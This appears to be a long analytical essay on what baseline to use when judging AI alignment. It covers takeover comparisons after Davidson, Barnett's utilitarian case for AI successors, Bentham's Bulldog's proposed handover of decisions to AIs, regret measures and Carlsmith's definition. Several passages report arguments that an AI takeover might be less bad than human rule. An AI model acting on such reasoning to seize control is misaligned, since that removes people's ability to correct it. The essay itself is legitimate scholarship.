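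Several commenters thought this made the models look better than they are. One argued that humans also profess better values than they act on, and that AIs facing the same temptations would probably behave much as humans do. Another noted that some models seem more generous than the typical Western human in simulated money games, but the models have nothing to gain or lose in those games.

For a takeover, the second comparison is the relevant one, because a human or AI that seizes the world is not typical of its kind. Davidson pictures the possible values of humans and of AIs as two bell curves. The AI curve has a higher average but is wider, because nobody knows what values future AIs will have. If only agents with sufficiently bad values seize power, the width of the curve matters more than its average.

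Some invented numbers show how this can reverse the ranking. Let the quality of values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and suppose an agent seizes power if its score is below $c$. The average score of those who seize power is

$$\mu - \sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Give humans a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, give AIs a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30, and set $c$ at 30. About 2% of humans would seize power, with an average score of 26. About 16% of AIs would do so, with an average score of 14. The AIs are better on average, yet the ones that take over are worse.

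Davidson then qualifies this picture, saying that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on its restraint, meaning its willingness to cooperate, obey the law and respect other people's freedom, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. An AI with good goals but no restraint would still want control in order to pursue them. A takeover would therefore show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good goals.

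The formula can account for this. Suppose the same 2% of humans and 16% of AIs seize power because they have the least restraint. The term after the minus sign is then multiplied by $\rho$, the correlation between restraint and good values.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Average score of humans who take over | Average score of AIs that take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 46 |
| 0.45 | 39 | 39 |
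| 1 | 26 | 14 |

The correlation may differ between humans and AIs. Davidson suspects that the people most willing to take over the world are self-obsessed, manipulative and callous, which would make the correlation high for humans. If it is 0.8 for humans and 0.3 for AIs, humans score 31 and AIs score 46. These figures are illustrative, not estimates, but they show that the disagreement is about how much could be inferred from a takeover about the goals of whoever carried it out.

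Davidson gives further reasons to fear a human takeover more than an AI one. People can be sadistic or vengeful, while an AI with strange goals would have no particular wish to hurt anyone. A human ruler might also mishandle threats or dangerous new technology, although following AI advice could prevent this. On the other hand, a dictator who already has everything has less reason to mistreat people than he had while rising to power. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad, but he describes his piece as a rough note in which he has limited confidence.

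### Replies about the spread of AI values

Much of Davidson's case depends on his belief that AIs will care about things humans recognise. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and machines both pick up. One commenter replied that the history of machine learning suggests otherwise, since systems trained by reward often learn a different goal from the intended one. For example, a network meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers. Someone else objected that this was a different point, because "rulers" is a human concept even though it was not the intended one. The first commenter accepted the criticism but still expected the accidental goals of more complex systems to be harder to express in human terms, though they admitted they had no strong evidence for this.

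Another reply was that good behaviour in training reveals little about a very capable AI. It would behave well to earn its reward whatever its goals were, so training would not favour good goals over bad ones. If alignment is that hard, the wide curve in Davidson's picture has almost no area at the good end. Learning that an AI had taken over would then hardly change anyone's estimate of its values, because that estimate would already be very low.

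A third commenter argued that Davidson would be right if alignment is easy, as it might be if developers kept to training on text followed by a little human feedback. He would be wrong if they relied heavily on rewards for getting results. Davidson concedes part of this in his note. He expects a large share of future training to consist of automated tasks such as coding and games, which reward a model for making progress and using resources well and have little to do with kindness. He says AIs with drives like these might waste large parts of the future, though he would still expect them to create a good deal that humans value.

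One commenter also argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unpredictable goals could easily bring it about. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to test the claim about humans, because past conquerors needed other people's cooperation. A Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine he liked better might kill more than 95% of humanity and dominate the rest, which this commenter considered ethically not much different from extinction. The first commenter considered it very different, because the survivors might one day change their world, and because most of what people want, even cruel people, involves other people. But a dictator might find AI companions just as satisfying, which would undermine the second reason.

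How much harm a human tyrant does may also depend on distance. Most dictators have vicious preferences about the people around them and hardly any about other galaxies, so one commenter expected human tyranny to leave most of the universe in fairly good shape, with the worst conditions near the tyrant. Another thought a ruler determined to live forever would send probes to seize every reachable resource and leave none for anyone else.

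One reader suggested that anyone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average world in which AI is in control with the average world in which humans control advanced AI, not with human control at its best. This reader was not confident that even the US government would use such control well. Somebody refined the suggestion by arguing that extra work on alignment makes a difference only in close cases, so the right comparison is between worlds where people barely succeeded at alignment and worlds where they barely failed. An AI that was nearly aligned would probably keep some human values, so this comparison favours AI more than a comparison of overall averages would.

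### Actual humans rather than ideal ones

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, makes the broader objection that people who call unaligned AI a disaster tend to compare it with humanity at its most thoughtful, when they should compare it with the humans who would actually be in charge. He mostly argues from total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing or satisfied preferences, whoever has them.

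From that point of view, an AI that replaced humanity would differ from an asteroid that destroyed it, because the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. Barnett thinks its members could well be conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and in humans, whose last common ancestor was something like a flatworm, so it may be a common product of complex minds. The AIs' preferences would probably not be random, since developers train AIs largely on human writing. A conscious AI that enjoyed making paperclips would get real satisfaction from them, just as a person does from an expensive watch.

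Humans are not very utilitarian. They spend most of their money on themselves and their families, breed animals to eat them, and prefer to leave wild habitats alone however much the animals there suffer. Barnett concludes that AIs might do as well as humans or better by utilitarian standards, so the value of alignment is unclear from this perspective.

Barnett does not reach the same conclusion from every perspective. Anyone who cares about the people now alive, as he does, has good reason to want aligned AI, because it would protect them and make them richer. So does anyone who wants the human species to continue for its own sake, a preference Barnett rejects as a bias towards one's own species. Whether human government is a high or low standard depends on the values in $v$.

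One critic replied to Barnett that most of the value in a distant future would come from people who set out to create it, and very little from ordinary economic activity. If a tenth of resources belonged to thoughtful altruists and each unit they spent did a hundred times as much good as a unit spent elsewhere, their tenth would produce about eleven times as much value as the other nine-tenths. They might get more than a tenth, because people who care about status would bid against one another for land on Earth and leave most of the computing power to be bought cheaply. On this view, the comparison depends on whether a world run by humans would contain more such altruists than a world run by AIs. The critic expected it would, because thoughtful humans seem likely to reach similar conclusions after long reflection, while the training of AIs may leave them with odd and specific aims.

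Another critic put the point in a small model. Suppose there are a million sets of values that somebody with human moral concepts could hold. Humans hold a thousand of them, and yours is among the thousand. An AI aligned with humanity gives each of the thousand equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some random selection of $S$ values from the million. The chance that yours is among them is $S/1{,}000{,}000$, and its weight if present is $1/S$, so its expected weight is

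$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{1}{S} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

For anybody whose values are already represented, drawing a new set at random is a bad bet, a thousand times worse in this example.

Barnett answered that the same reasoning counts against the next generation of humans. Their values are also unknown, and hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, yet few people see their grandchildren as a catastrophe. The critic agreed that future humans might have terrible values but expected them to be more like present humans than unaligned AIs would be, because present and future humans share so much background.

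They disagreed most about whether utilitarian values are an accident of human history. Barnett thinks that wanting to create many good experiences is a simple idea that other intelligent beings could easily reach. If so, the model is wrong to treat each set of values as a random draw. The critic suspected that humans arrived at the idea because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. Animals had to learn and think with the same brain at the same time, and pain may have evolved to solve that problem. In current AI systems, training adjusts the network separately from the thinking, so an AI may never have needed anything similar. Barnett replied that AIs might equally turn out to be more conscious than humans. That is possible, but it only supports being uncertain. Someone who starts from a human-run world with some of what she values would need a positive reason to expect more of it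 from AIs.

### Successors worth having

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors to humanity, a question he thought hardly anyone had worked on. He had noticed that many people expect to be happy for AI "descendants" whatever they choose to do. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) made an evolutionary argument for this intuition. It argues that future AIs are literally our descendants rather than rival aliens, and that natural selection does not favour those who put their own generation ahead of later ones. Even if this is true, natural selection does not determine what is morally right, and it also favoured much of the selfishness that makes human rulers dangerous.

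Christiano had already questioned the comparison of AIs to children. People who make it picture AIs spreading through the universe and making strange art. He wrote that it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to the companies we create, and to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising profit.

Moral standing does not settle the matter either. *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI*, a summary of Christiano's argument, reports that he sees a subtle relation between deserving moral concern and being a desirable successor. Animals deserve moral concern, but few people would want them to govern. In the discussion of his essay, one participant suggested that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences, because its preferences determine what it does with everything else. Barnett gives more weight to whether AIs would be conscious.

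To show that a good unaligned successor is conceivable, Christiano imagined a deliberately implausible way of building AI. Developers simulate the Earth until evolution produces an intelligent species. When its civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, the developers show the species the real world and hand over control. Its members run on computers and think perhaps a thousand times as fast as we do, so they soon overtake us. They might be decent even though nobody has aligned them with humans.

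The developers could rerun the simulation and choose a species that seemed kind. One test is whether the species, in our position, would hand control to a civilisation it had simulated and judged to be kind. The species must be selective, because one that would hand control to anyone offers no more protection than a random choice. Readers doubted that humans could run the test, because predicting the politics of an alien species might be as hard as alignment, and its members might realise that somebody was watching and change their behaviour.

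One reader objected that a successor we would be glad to have is aligned by definition. The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano means intent alignment, which the simulated species lacks. The species might still have outcome alignment, even when human government is the baseline.

Christiano still preferred aligned AI, largely because it keeps more options open. Humans who control an aligned AI can later decide to hand control to some other kind of mind, but they probably can't reverse a handover they regret. Barnett disputes that waiting is neutral. He argues that every generation gives way to another, so the choice is between being replaced by younger humans and being replaced by AIs, and calling the first "keeping options open" assumes that human values are special. His objection is fair for anyone who counts the deaths of people now living against delay. But the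 asymmetry remains, because a later generation of humans could still choose AI successors, while AIs that had taken over would be unlikely to bring humans back.

### A deliberate handover

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further than Davidson or Christiano, arguing that the best future is one in which humans deliberately hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics and change their minds when they find good arguments. On this view, AIs could be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to handle decisions that are too urgent for a parliament.

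The essay ranks three kinds of future. In the best, AIs discover which values are correct, if any are, and act on them. In the second, there are no correct values, and AIs follow a compromise between the moral theories that people would hold after careful reflection. If half of humanity ended up with one theory, 30% with a second and 20% with a third, the AIs would decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions would. In the third, nobody guides the future by any particular values. Bentham's Bulldog expects this outcome if humans stay in charge, and guesses that each kind of future is worth less than a tenth of the one above it, which would put continued human rule below 1% of the best achievable future.

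Such a low figure rests on the idea that small moral mistakes could have enormous consequences. Some philosophers hold that adding any happy life improves the world, while others hold that a new life improves it only if that life is well above barely worth living. A universe arranged to suit the second group might achieve 1% of the value the first group thinks possible, and the second group might consider a universe arranged to suit the first actively bad. Past societies accepted slavery and torture, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake. Most future minds may be digital, and humans could neglect them as they now neglect the suffering of wild animals.

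These stakes also count against a handover to AIs. If getting one question in population ethics wrong loses 99% of the value, an AI that confidently gets it wrong loses that much too, and does so more efficiently than a divided human society would. The case for a handover depends on AIs being much better at moral philosophy than humans, and on humans being able to tell. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that nobody hand over control before there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, have stable preferences, will not lock in their current values and have already managed smaller things well, such as a company. One suggested check on their philosophical ability is to ask professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at it than the best humans. These precautions are sensible, but they keep human judgement as the standard until the handover.

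Bentham's Bulldog gives several answers to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise humans. Representative democracy is already a kind of handover, since voters leave most decisions to politicians. Democratic participation may also matter only because it produces good decisions. If most future minds are digital, keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more minds than a handover would, because the only way to stop digital minds from governing would be to deny them the vote. The essay cites a rough estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human.

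The comparison with representative democracy is the weakest of these. Representatives know that voters can dismiss them. Once AIs controlled the legal system, as the proposal eventually requires, people could dismiss them only if the AIs allowed it. One commenter on Davidson's note suggested a version that keeps the power of dismissal. An AI guardian would serve a fixed term, and humans could then choose a different model or end the arrangement. A model that does not change while in office would also be less open to corruption than a human. But the plan assumes that the guardian will leave when its term ends, which is the hardest part to guarantee.

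Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans are unlikely to stay in charge forever, because AIs will be so much more capable, and that human values would change greatly over that time anyway. If so, permanent human government is probably not an option, and it would be odd to reject a handover to AIs for falling short of it.

### When the governed cannot follow what the AI does

Human government is a usable standard only if humans can judge how an AI's results compare with their own. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* uses a parable to suggest that they might not be able to. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, so that the humans do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. He then writes seven short memoirs by humans who live under different arrangements.

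| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyday tasks such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, and the humans have no idea why |
| 2 | Whatever lets them kill anteaters near ant colonies | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| 3 | Study the world freely, but help only as before | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and let it spread |
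| 4 | Tell the ants things, but never act | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| 5 | Take only actions that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the ant hill and other sacred things unchanged | The ants are safe on Earth while humans fill the galaxy to protect them |
| 7 | Whatever a council decides the ants would want if they understood | Some ants travel at close to the speed of light |

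Conitzer's target is alignment research, and he takes no side on whether a superintelligent AI ought to be free. But we can also compare each arrangement with a world that ants govern by themselves. The fungus would presumably have killed those ants too, and nobody would have built bridges for them. So the first, third, fourth and fifth arrangements probably match or beat the ant-governed baseline, and by this kind of standard the ants should be content with them, even though people who know what humans can do will find the results pitiful.

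Only the second case, the anteater farm, clearly falls below the baseline. Conitzer says the ants would think it worse than having no humans at all if they understood it, but an ant has no concept of such a farm. Comparing the farm with a world without humans gives the right answer here, even though the ants can't make that comparison.

The last two arrangements may well leave the ants better off than they would be alone, but it is hard to say that the ants govern anything. In the seventh, the council has stopped asking the ants what they want, and its members disagree about what ants would want in situations no ant could imagine. An ant would have to become something other than an ant to understand the question. Conitzer observes that if the council stopped interpreting the ants' wishes and simply maximised their pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting mainly on its own idea of what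 is good for them.

The gap between humans and AI may never be that large. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will reach only what a gifted person could understand after a lifetime of study, and then people could still usefully weigh in on decisions. He is not persuaded, since humans appeared recently and already struggle to understand quantum physics intuitively. He finds it more realistic that some AI will be vastly better than us at particular things, such as engineering, without surpassing us at everything. People could then understand many of its results well enough to judge them against those of human government.

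### Who rules, or how people fare

Barnett asked the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose definition of solving the alignment problem requires avoiding a bad AI takeover, about a scenario in which AIs with legal rights lawfully gain most of the wealth and power while humans thrive. The scenario separates human welfare from human power, which the human-government standard usually combines.

Existing law does not settle whether this future meets the standard, because it does not let AIs own property or vote and would have to be changed first. If human legislators changed it, every later step could be lawful and leave human rights intact, but humans would no longer run the world.

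A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let the value of a future be

$$v = w + k\,g,$$

where $w$ is how well people live, $g$ is 1 if humans govern and 0 if they do not, and $k$ is how much human government is worth for its own sake. Suppose people score 70 under human government and 85 in Barnett's scenario. The AI-run world meets the standard if $k$ is 15 or less. Bentham's Bulldog, who finds it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value, could set $k$ near 0. A person who would rather live in a poorer republic than under the kindest of empires would set it well above 15.

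Many people who care about human government want it mainly as insurance, and for them $k$ can be 0. Let $p$ be the chance that the AIs later stop treating humans well, and suppose that human lives would then score 0. The AI-run future is at least as good on average only if

$$85\,(1-p) \geq 70,$$

so $p$ can be at most about 18%. Davidson's confidence that AIs will have recognisable and broadly decent goals is a reason to think the risk is small. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a reason to think it is not. By the end of Barnett's scenario nobody needs human labour, taxes or soldiers, so people would depend entirely on the continuing goodwill of the AIs and on laws that the AIs could change.

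A narrower standard, under which humans govern themselves but not everything else, might avoid some of the conflict. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which humans keep full control of the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people have no strong wishes about distant galaxies, so they would give up little that they care about. But the AIs would then hold nearly all the resources that anyone could use to enforce the deal, so humans would have to rely on them to honour it.

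## Standards that reject the status quo: the best achievable outcome and the AI's intentions

Every baseline described so far is a world that people might have had anyway, and an AI passes by matching or improving on it. Some researchers think this standard is far too low. They compare outcomes with the best one anyone could achieve, so a small improvement to the world may still count as an enormous loss. Others think alignment depends on what an AI is trying to do, which we can't learn by comparing worlds.

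### Regret

Regret is the best-case value minus the value the AI achieves. In simplified notation, Marklund and colleagues define best-case value as

$$V^+ = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_{\pi} V_w(\pi)\right].$$

Here $w$ is one possibility for both the world and the designer's wishes, and $V_w(\pi)$ is the expected value of following policy $\pi$ in that case. The maximum is inside the average, so the formula picks the best policy separately for each $w$, which a real agent can't do. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the agent may open only one. The best-case value is one prize, because an agent that knew the right door would always win. An agent that doesn't know wins half the time, so its regret is half a prize even though it made no mistake.

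Regret and the gain over the world without the AI always add up to the same total:

$$(V^+ - V) + (V - V^\emptyset) = V^+ - V^\emptyset.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the AI, so an AI with less regret than another in the same setting also compares better with the world without AI. The two measures therefore rank AIs in the same order and differ only in which AIs qualify as good enough.

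According to Marklund and colleagues, Brown and colleagues (2021) call a policy $\epsilon$-value aligned if its value is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in every state. With $\epsilon = 10$, an AI that falls 1 point short of the optimum in 999 states and 50 points short in the thousandth would fail, although its average shortfall is only about 1 point.

Fluri and colleagues (2025) use normalised regret, where 0 is the best case and 1 the worst. Their main result is that low training error does not guarantee low regret. A reward function learned from data may be nearly right on that data, but an agent that optimises it can seek out situations where the function is wrong.

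*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has an example in which even the lowest possible training loss doesn't prevent this. The example has three states, and the learned reward function scores each state by its long-run prospects. State 2 is unpleasant in itself, with a reward of −1, but it leads to a payoff of $M$ in state 3. The learned function gives state 2 a high score for that reason, and an agent that maximises the score stays there without ever collecting the payoff. Its average reward is −1 per step, while the best policy earns

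$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a parameter of the example between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $M = 10$, the best policy earns 0.75 per step, so the agent's regret is 1.75.

Researchers also use regret to evaluate language models. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies methods that steer a model's answers while it is in use. A reference policy generates a limited number of candidate responses, and the method favours those that a proxy reward scores highly. Regret is the true reward the method loses through imperfect alignment. The reference policy could also serve as a baseline. Suppose its answers average 50, the steered answers average 60 and the best possible answers would average 90. The regret is 30, which is useful to a researcher trying to improve the method, but a developer deciding whether to switch it on needs to know that it gains 10 over the reference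 policy.

Cross and colleagues show how regret can grow with an agent's power. At their railway junction, the agent agrees with humans about three settings of the switches but rates a crash above all of them. One of their model optimisers, called a Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by $e^{kg}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $g$ is the agent's value for the outcome and $k$ is its optimising power. If the four settings start out equally likely, the results are:

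| Optimising power $k$ | Expected human value | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

At $k = 0$ the agent hasn't changed anything, but regret is already 0.40 because randomly set switches are far from ideal. The agent is responsible only for the increase after that.

### A percentage of the best possible universe

Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, suggested applying a best-case standard to the whole universe. In an online exchange with Paul Christiano, he proposed calling an AI "X% aligned" if, given unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the maximum physically feasible value of the universe:

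$$X = 100 \times \frac{V_\infty}{V_{\max}}.$$

Dai offered this as a formal version of Christiano's informal idea of alignment. An AI with unlimited computing power would never fail for lack of computation, so its score would depend more on its goals.

Expressing alignment as a percentage requires choosing which outcome counts as 0% aligned, even though the proposal seems to need only the best outcome as a reference point. Suppose the best possible universe scores 100, an empty one 0 and the worst possible one −100. An AI that achieves a score of 20 is 20% aligned if the empty universe counts as 0% aligned. If the worst universe counts as 0% instead, the AI has covered 120 of the 200 points and is 60% aligned, which corresponds to a normalised regret of 0.4.

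Christiano objected that many things besides alignment affect how much of the universe's value anyone realises, such as whether a physics experiment accidentally destroys the world. Unlimited computing power would remove that danger, because the AI could work through every possible theory of physics before acting. But it would also remove most of the difficulties that Christiano regards as alignment problems. Dai's definition would also ignore mistakes that come from an imperfect model of human wishes, which Christiano doesn't count as alignment failures but thought extremely important in practice. An AI could score 100% with unlimited computing power and still behave badly on any computer people could build.

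Dai was willing to call such an AI "asymptotically aligned" and thought even this idea would take some work to define. He didn't mind that his definition ignored competition and limited computing power. He argued that researchers could first agree on what alignment means without these complications and then define terms such as "competitively aligned" and "feasibly aligned".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also judges futures by how much of their potential they realise. The top outcome on his 2022 scale, "strong utopia", realises at least 95% of the future's potential value. He expects this outcome if humans align a superintelligence with their ideal values, meaning roughly what they would want after thinking everything through. If they build one without aligning it, he thinks it will very likely destroy humanity. In that case, he gives a 90% chance of a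 universe with hardly any conscious experience and a 10% chance of one that is good on balance.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says many people who expect superintelligence think outcomes are effectively all or nothing, and that alignment decides which we get. If they were right, the choice of baseline would hardly matter, because a future near 0 fails any reasonable test and one near 100 passes. But Forethought argues that people need to prepare for much more than misaligned AI. An honest and helpful AI might only carry out the tasks it is given, and its users might not ask it to prevent the suffering of wild animals or digital minds.

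### How a better world can lose almost everything

The main argument for comparing outcomes with the best achievable one is that a future can be slightly better than today and still lack nearly all the value it could have had. Suppose the best possible future scores 1,000,000, the world without the AI scores 75, and the world with it scores 80. The AI passes a comparison with the world without it, because it adds 5 points, but it achieves less than 0.01% of what was possible. If people could never correct the course the AI had set, they would lose almost all of the future's potential value without noticing any harm.

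The size of the universe is one reason to think the best possible future might be far better than others. If value grows in proportion to the number of thriving solar systems, a civilisation that fills only one when it could have filled 100 billion achieves a hundred-billionth of the maximum value.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives another reason by arguing that a near-ideal future, which it calls "eutopia", is fragile. One of its models calculates the value of the future by multiplying several factors. With ten factors, a civilisation that achieves 80% on each gets only about 11% of the possible value, and one that is perfect on nine but achieves 1% on the tenth gets 1%. A free, rich and happy society could do that badly because of a single mistake about which beings deserve moral concern.

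Both reasons depend on the value function. If the value of $n$ thriving solar systems is $n/(n+1)$, one solar system already provides half of the maximum, so a good future on Earth is far from a total loss. The factors also may not multiply, and adding them would give the civilisation with one failure about 90% rather than 1%.

A theorem by Cross and colleagues suggests that people who would be content with many different futures can tolerate more error in aligning an AI. In their finite model, alignment training limits the share of states on which the agent and humans disagree. When people consider no state perfect, as at the railway junction, a fully catastrophic value function can pass if the training allows disagreement on one state. But if they consider 99 out of 1,000 states perfect and have at least three levels of value, no such function can pass unless the training allows disagreement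 on at least 100 states. Less extreme failures can still pass when the training allows fewer disagreements.

When the best outcome is worth far more than the others, comparing expected values can favor reckless gambles. In the earlier example, the best future is worth 1,000,000 and the world without AI is worth 75. If extinction is worth 0, an AI with a 1% chance of producing the best future and a 99% chance of killing everyone has an expected value of 10,000. Its expected regret is 990,000, compared with 999,925 for leaving it switched off. The gamble also passes a comparison with the world without AI, because 10,000 is more than 75. Using a different reference world doesn't solve the problem, so anyone who wants to reject this gamble has to value outcomes differently or stop comparing expected values.

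The best achievable outcome is still a useful standard, because people who plan for the long term can use it to see how much they could lose through complacency. But it is hard to use in practice as a test of whether to switch on a particular AI, because nobody knows how good the best achievable outcome is.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano published his own definition in April 2018, after further discussion with Dai. Under this definition, an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is doing her best. She may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or not know something about her employer's tastes and still be aligned with him. Learning more would make her better at her job without making her more aligned.

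In Christiano's example, an AI goes to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the AI was trying to get whatever the operator wanted and was wrong about what that was. An aligned AI would also try to find out what the operator wants, weighing how much the choice matters to the operator against how annoying a question would be.

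He admits that the definition is imprecise. It isn't clear what "trying" means for a machine, and the machine may not have the goal that developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but few people try to have as many descendants as possible. "What the operator wants" is even harder to define.

Christiano objects that defining alignment by long-term outcomes makes it cover every cause of a good or bad future. Preventing a physics disaster, for example, would count as alignment research. He would also exclude cases where an AI gives in to someone who threatens to blow up the world, when its operators would have wanted it to refuse. Or an AI might miss a surprising moral argument for developing faster and so lose half of the universe's value. That loss would lower Dai's percentage by 50 points, but Christiano doesn't consider it a failure of alignment, because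 people would face the same question without AI.

Dai worried that this division makes the excluded problems look less urgent. An AI that sincerely tries to help might give people new powers faster than their moral judgement can adapt, or persuade them with a moral argument that is compelling but wrong. Christiano later agreed that he shouldn't have used a definition to suggest priorities. He still wanted to keep the problems separate so that people could discuss and compare them.

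### A railway AI that cannot see people

Another online discussion began with the claim that alignment is whatever makes turning on an AI a good idea. A critic replied that this describes the whole universe rather than the AI. In the critic's example, an AI decides which train goes on which track, and it can detect the trains but nothing else on the tracks. The critic argued that whether this AI is aligned shouldn't depend on whether somebody happens to be standing on the tracks.

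The defender answered that "a good idea" refers to what the designers have reason to believe, not to what actually happens. This deals with bad luck, but the verdict still depends on where the AI operates. Suppose it sends 100 trains a year down a side track. If the line is fenced, a person is on that track one time in a million, so the AI hits somebody about once in 10,000 years. If people use the line as a footpath, a person is there one time in a thousand, and the AI hits somebody about once in ten years. Designers who know this would have good reason to switch on the AI on the fenced line but not on the other, even though its program and aims are the same on both.

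*Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits "misalignment"* raises the same question with a case written up as an incident report. After seven collisions on an icy road near a ski resort, a navigation system diverts 5,000 vehicles in two hours onto a county road with little winter maintenance. The road has no mobile reception, so the system can't detect the 14-mile traffic jam that forms and keeps sending cars. Hundreds of people spend the night stranded in the snow. They might well have been better off without the system, but its goal was not obviously at fault. Its operators needed better information, including the total traffic from all diversions, which they had not been tracking.

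Both kinds of judgement are useful here. An engineer who wants to repair the system needs to know whether its goals or its information went wrong. A railway regulator deciding whether to allow this AI on this line needs to know more than whether its intentions are good.

### The reply from defenders of outcome alignment

Defenders of outcome alignment answer that people would have to invent the concept if it didn't exist. One of them argued that researchers should focus on the results they want, even if that makes the definition less tidy, because a precise technical idea such as intent is at best a rough proxy for those results. A field can make progress on the proxy while the real danger remains.

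They also deny that the word "alignment" naturally refers to motives. Two countries can be aligned for a time without caring about each other, and engineers align the parts of a machine that has no goals. A critic found it strange to call an AI aligned if it wanted to murder everyone and held back only because it couldn't get away with it. The defender replied that many political alliances seemed similar.

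The critic has a point about stability. The world may be better off for years with an AI of that kind than without it, but only while its safeguards work. A definition based on outcomes has to include the chance that they fail, so the AI's motives matter as evidence about what will happen later.

A weaker version of outcome alignment avoids much of Christiano's objection. It requires that people can use advanced AI for at least some ambitious purposes without accidentally causing anything terrible by the operator's own standards, but it doesn't require them to realise the full value of the universe. It is still stricter than requiring only good intentions, because a moral mistake by the developers must not automatically lead to catastrophe.

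### Carlsmith's definition

Joe Carlsmith combines a limited concern with outcomes and a concern with what people intend. The 2025 version of *What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets four conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Humans avoid losing control to rogue AIs | No reference world |
| Benefits | Some humans gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI | What well-directed superintelligent AI could do for them |
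| Creation | Someone builds superintelligent AI agents | Human ability, which the AI must far exceed |
| Elicitation | People can safely draw on the agents' main useful abilities | How well the agents would perform if they tried their best |

Failing to achieve Safety means failing on the alignment problem, whatever else goes well. Achieving Safety without Benefits is a "costly non-failure", and achieving both is a "victory". People can achieve victory without meeting the other two conditions, for example by getting the benefits from narrower AI systems or from enhanced human minds. They solve the alignment problem in Carlsmith's sense only if they meet all four conditions.

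Like regret, Benefits and Elicitation compare an outcome with a better one and measure the shortfall. The word "main" allows for some shortfall, since people need only get roughly what a well-directed superintelligence could offer. Carlsmith also uses a lower reference point than Dai or Soares. His is an AI that is vastly better than human experts, not the most powerful AI that physics permits. People also need only have access to the benefits, so the condition is still met if they could use AI to cure cancer but choose not to.

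Safety depends on whether humans lose control to rogue AIs, not on a comparison of worlds. An AI goes rogue if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, and humans lose control if rogue AIs end up dominant, with people sidelined or dead. Carlsmith prefers "loss of control" to "takeover" because many AIs could cause it without coordinating. Safety doesn't fail if people hand over power voluntarily, as in the scenario Barnett put to him, however badly things turn out. It also doesn't fail if a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI obeys.

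This makes human intentions central, and they can be unclear. For example, a developer's written rules might imply that an AI should lie in a situation that the people who wrote them never considered. Carlsmith thinks it is often enough to prevent behaviour that those people would have firmly rejected after a little reflection. This test also uses a counterfactual, but it concerns what a few people would have said rather than how the world would have gone.

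Carlsmith leaves the AI's motives open. An AI that people can use safely because they limit its options may meet his standard, which therefore differs from Christiano's intent alignment. Carlsmith also doesn't require "complete alignment", in which AIs fully share the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. People usually argue for that requirement by assuming that nobody could restrain or correct a superintelligence, so its goals would have to be exactly right from the start. Carlsmith expects limits on an AI's options, rules such as not lying, and human correction to help keep AI safe.

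An AI project can meet all four conditions in a world that is worse than one without AI. A totalitarian government might control the benefits, or a less careful developer's rogue AI might already be loose. Conversely, a safety failure may leave people better off, as in Carlsmith's example of an AI that goes rogue but has better values than the human dictator it would otherwise have served.

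## Which counterfactual: no AI, later AI or a rival's AI

"Without the AI" can describe at least four worlds. The present might stay exactly as it is, or human history might continue without advanced AI. People might build the AI later, when they know more about making it safe. Or one developer might withhold its system while rivals keep theirs on the market. The AI in the opening example brought the world to 70 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 60 for the present held fixed and 75 for human history continuing. Two more invented scores complete the comparison:

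| World without the AI | Score | The AI's 70 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Present held fixed | 60 | 10 points above |
| Human history continues without advanced AI | 75 | 5 points below |
| People build a safer version ten years later | 85 | 15 points below |
| This developer withholds its system, rivals don't | 68 | 2 points above |

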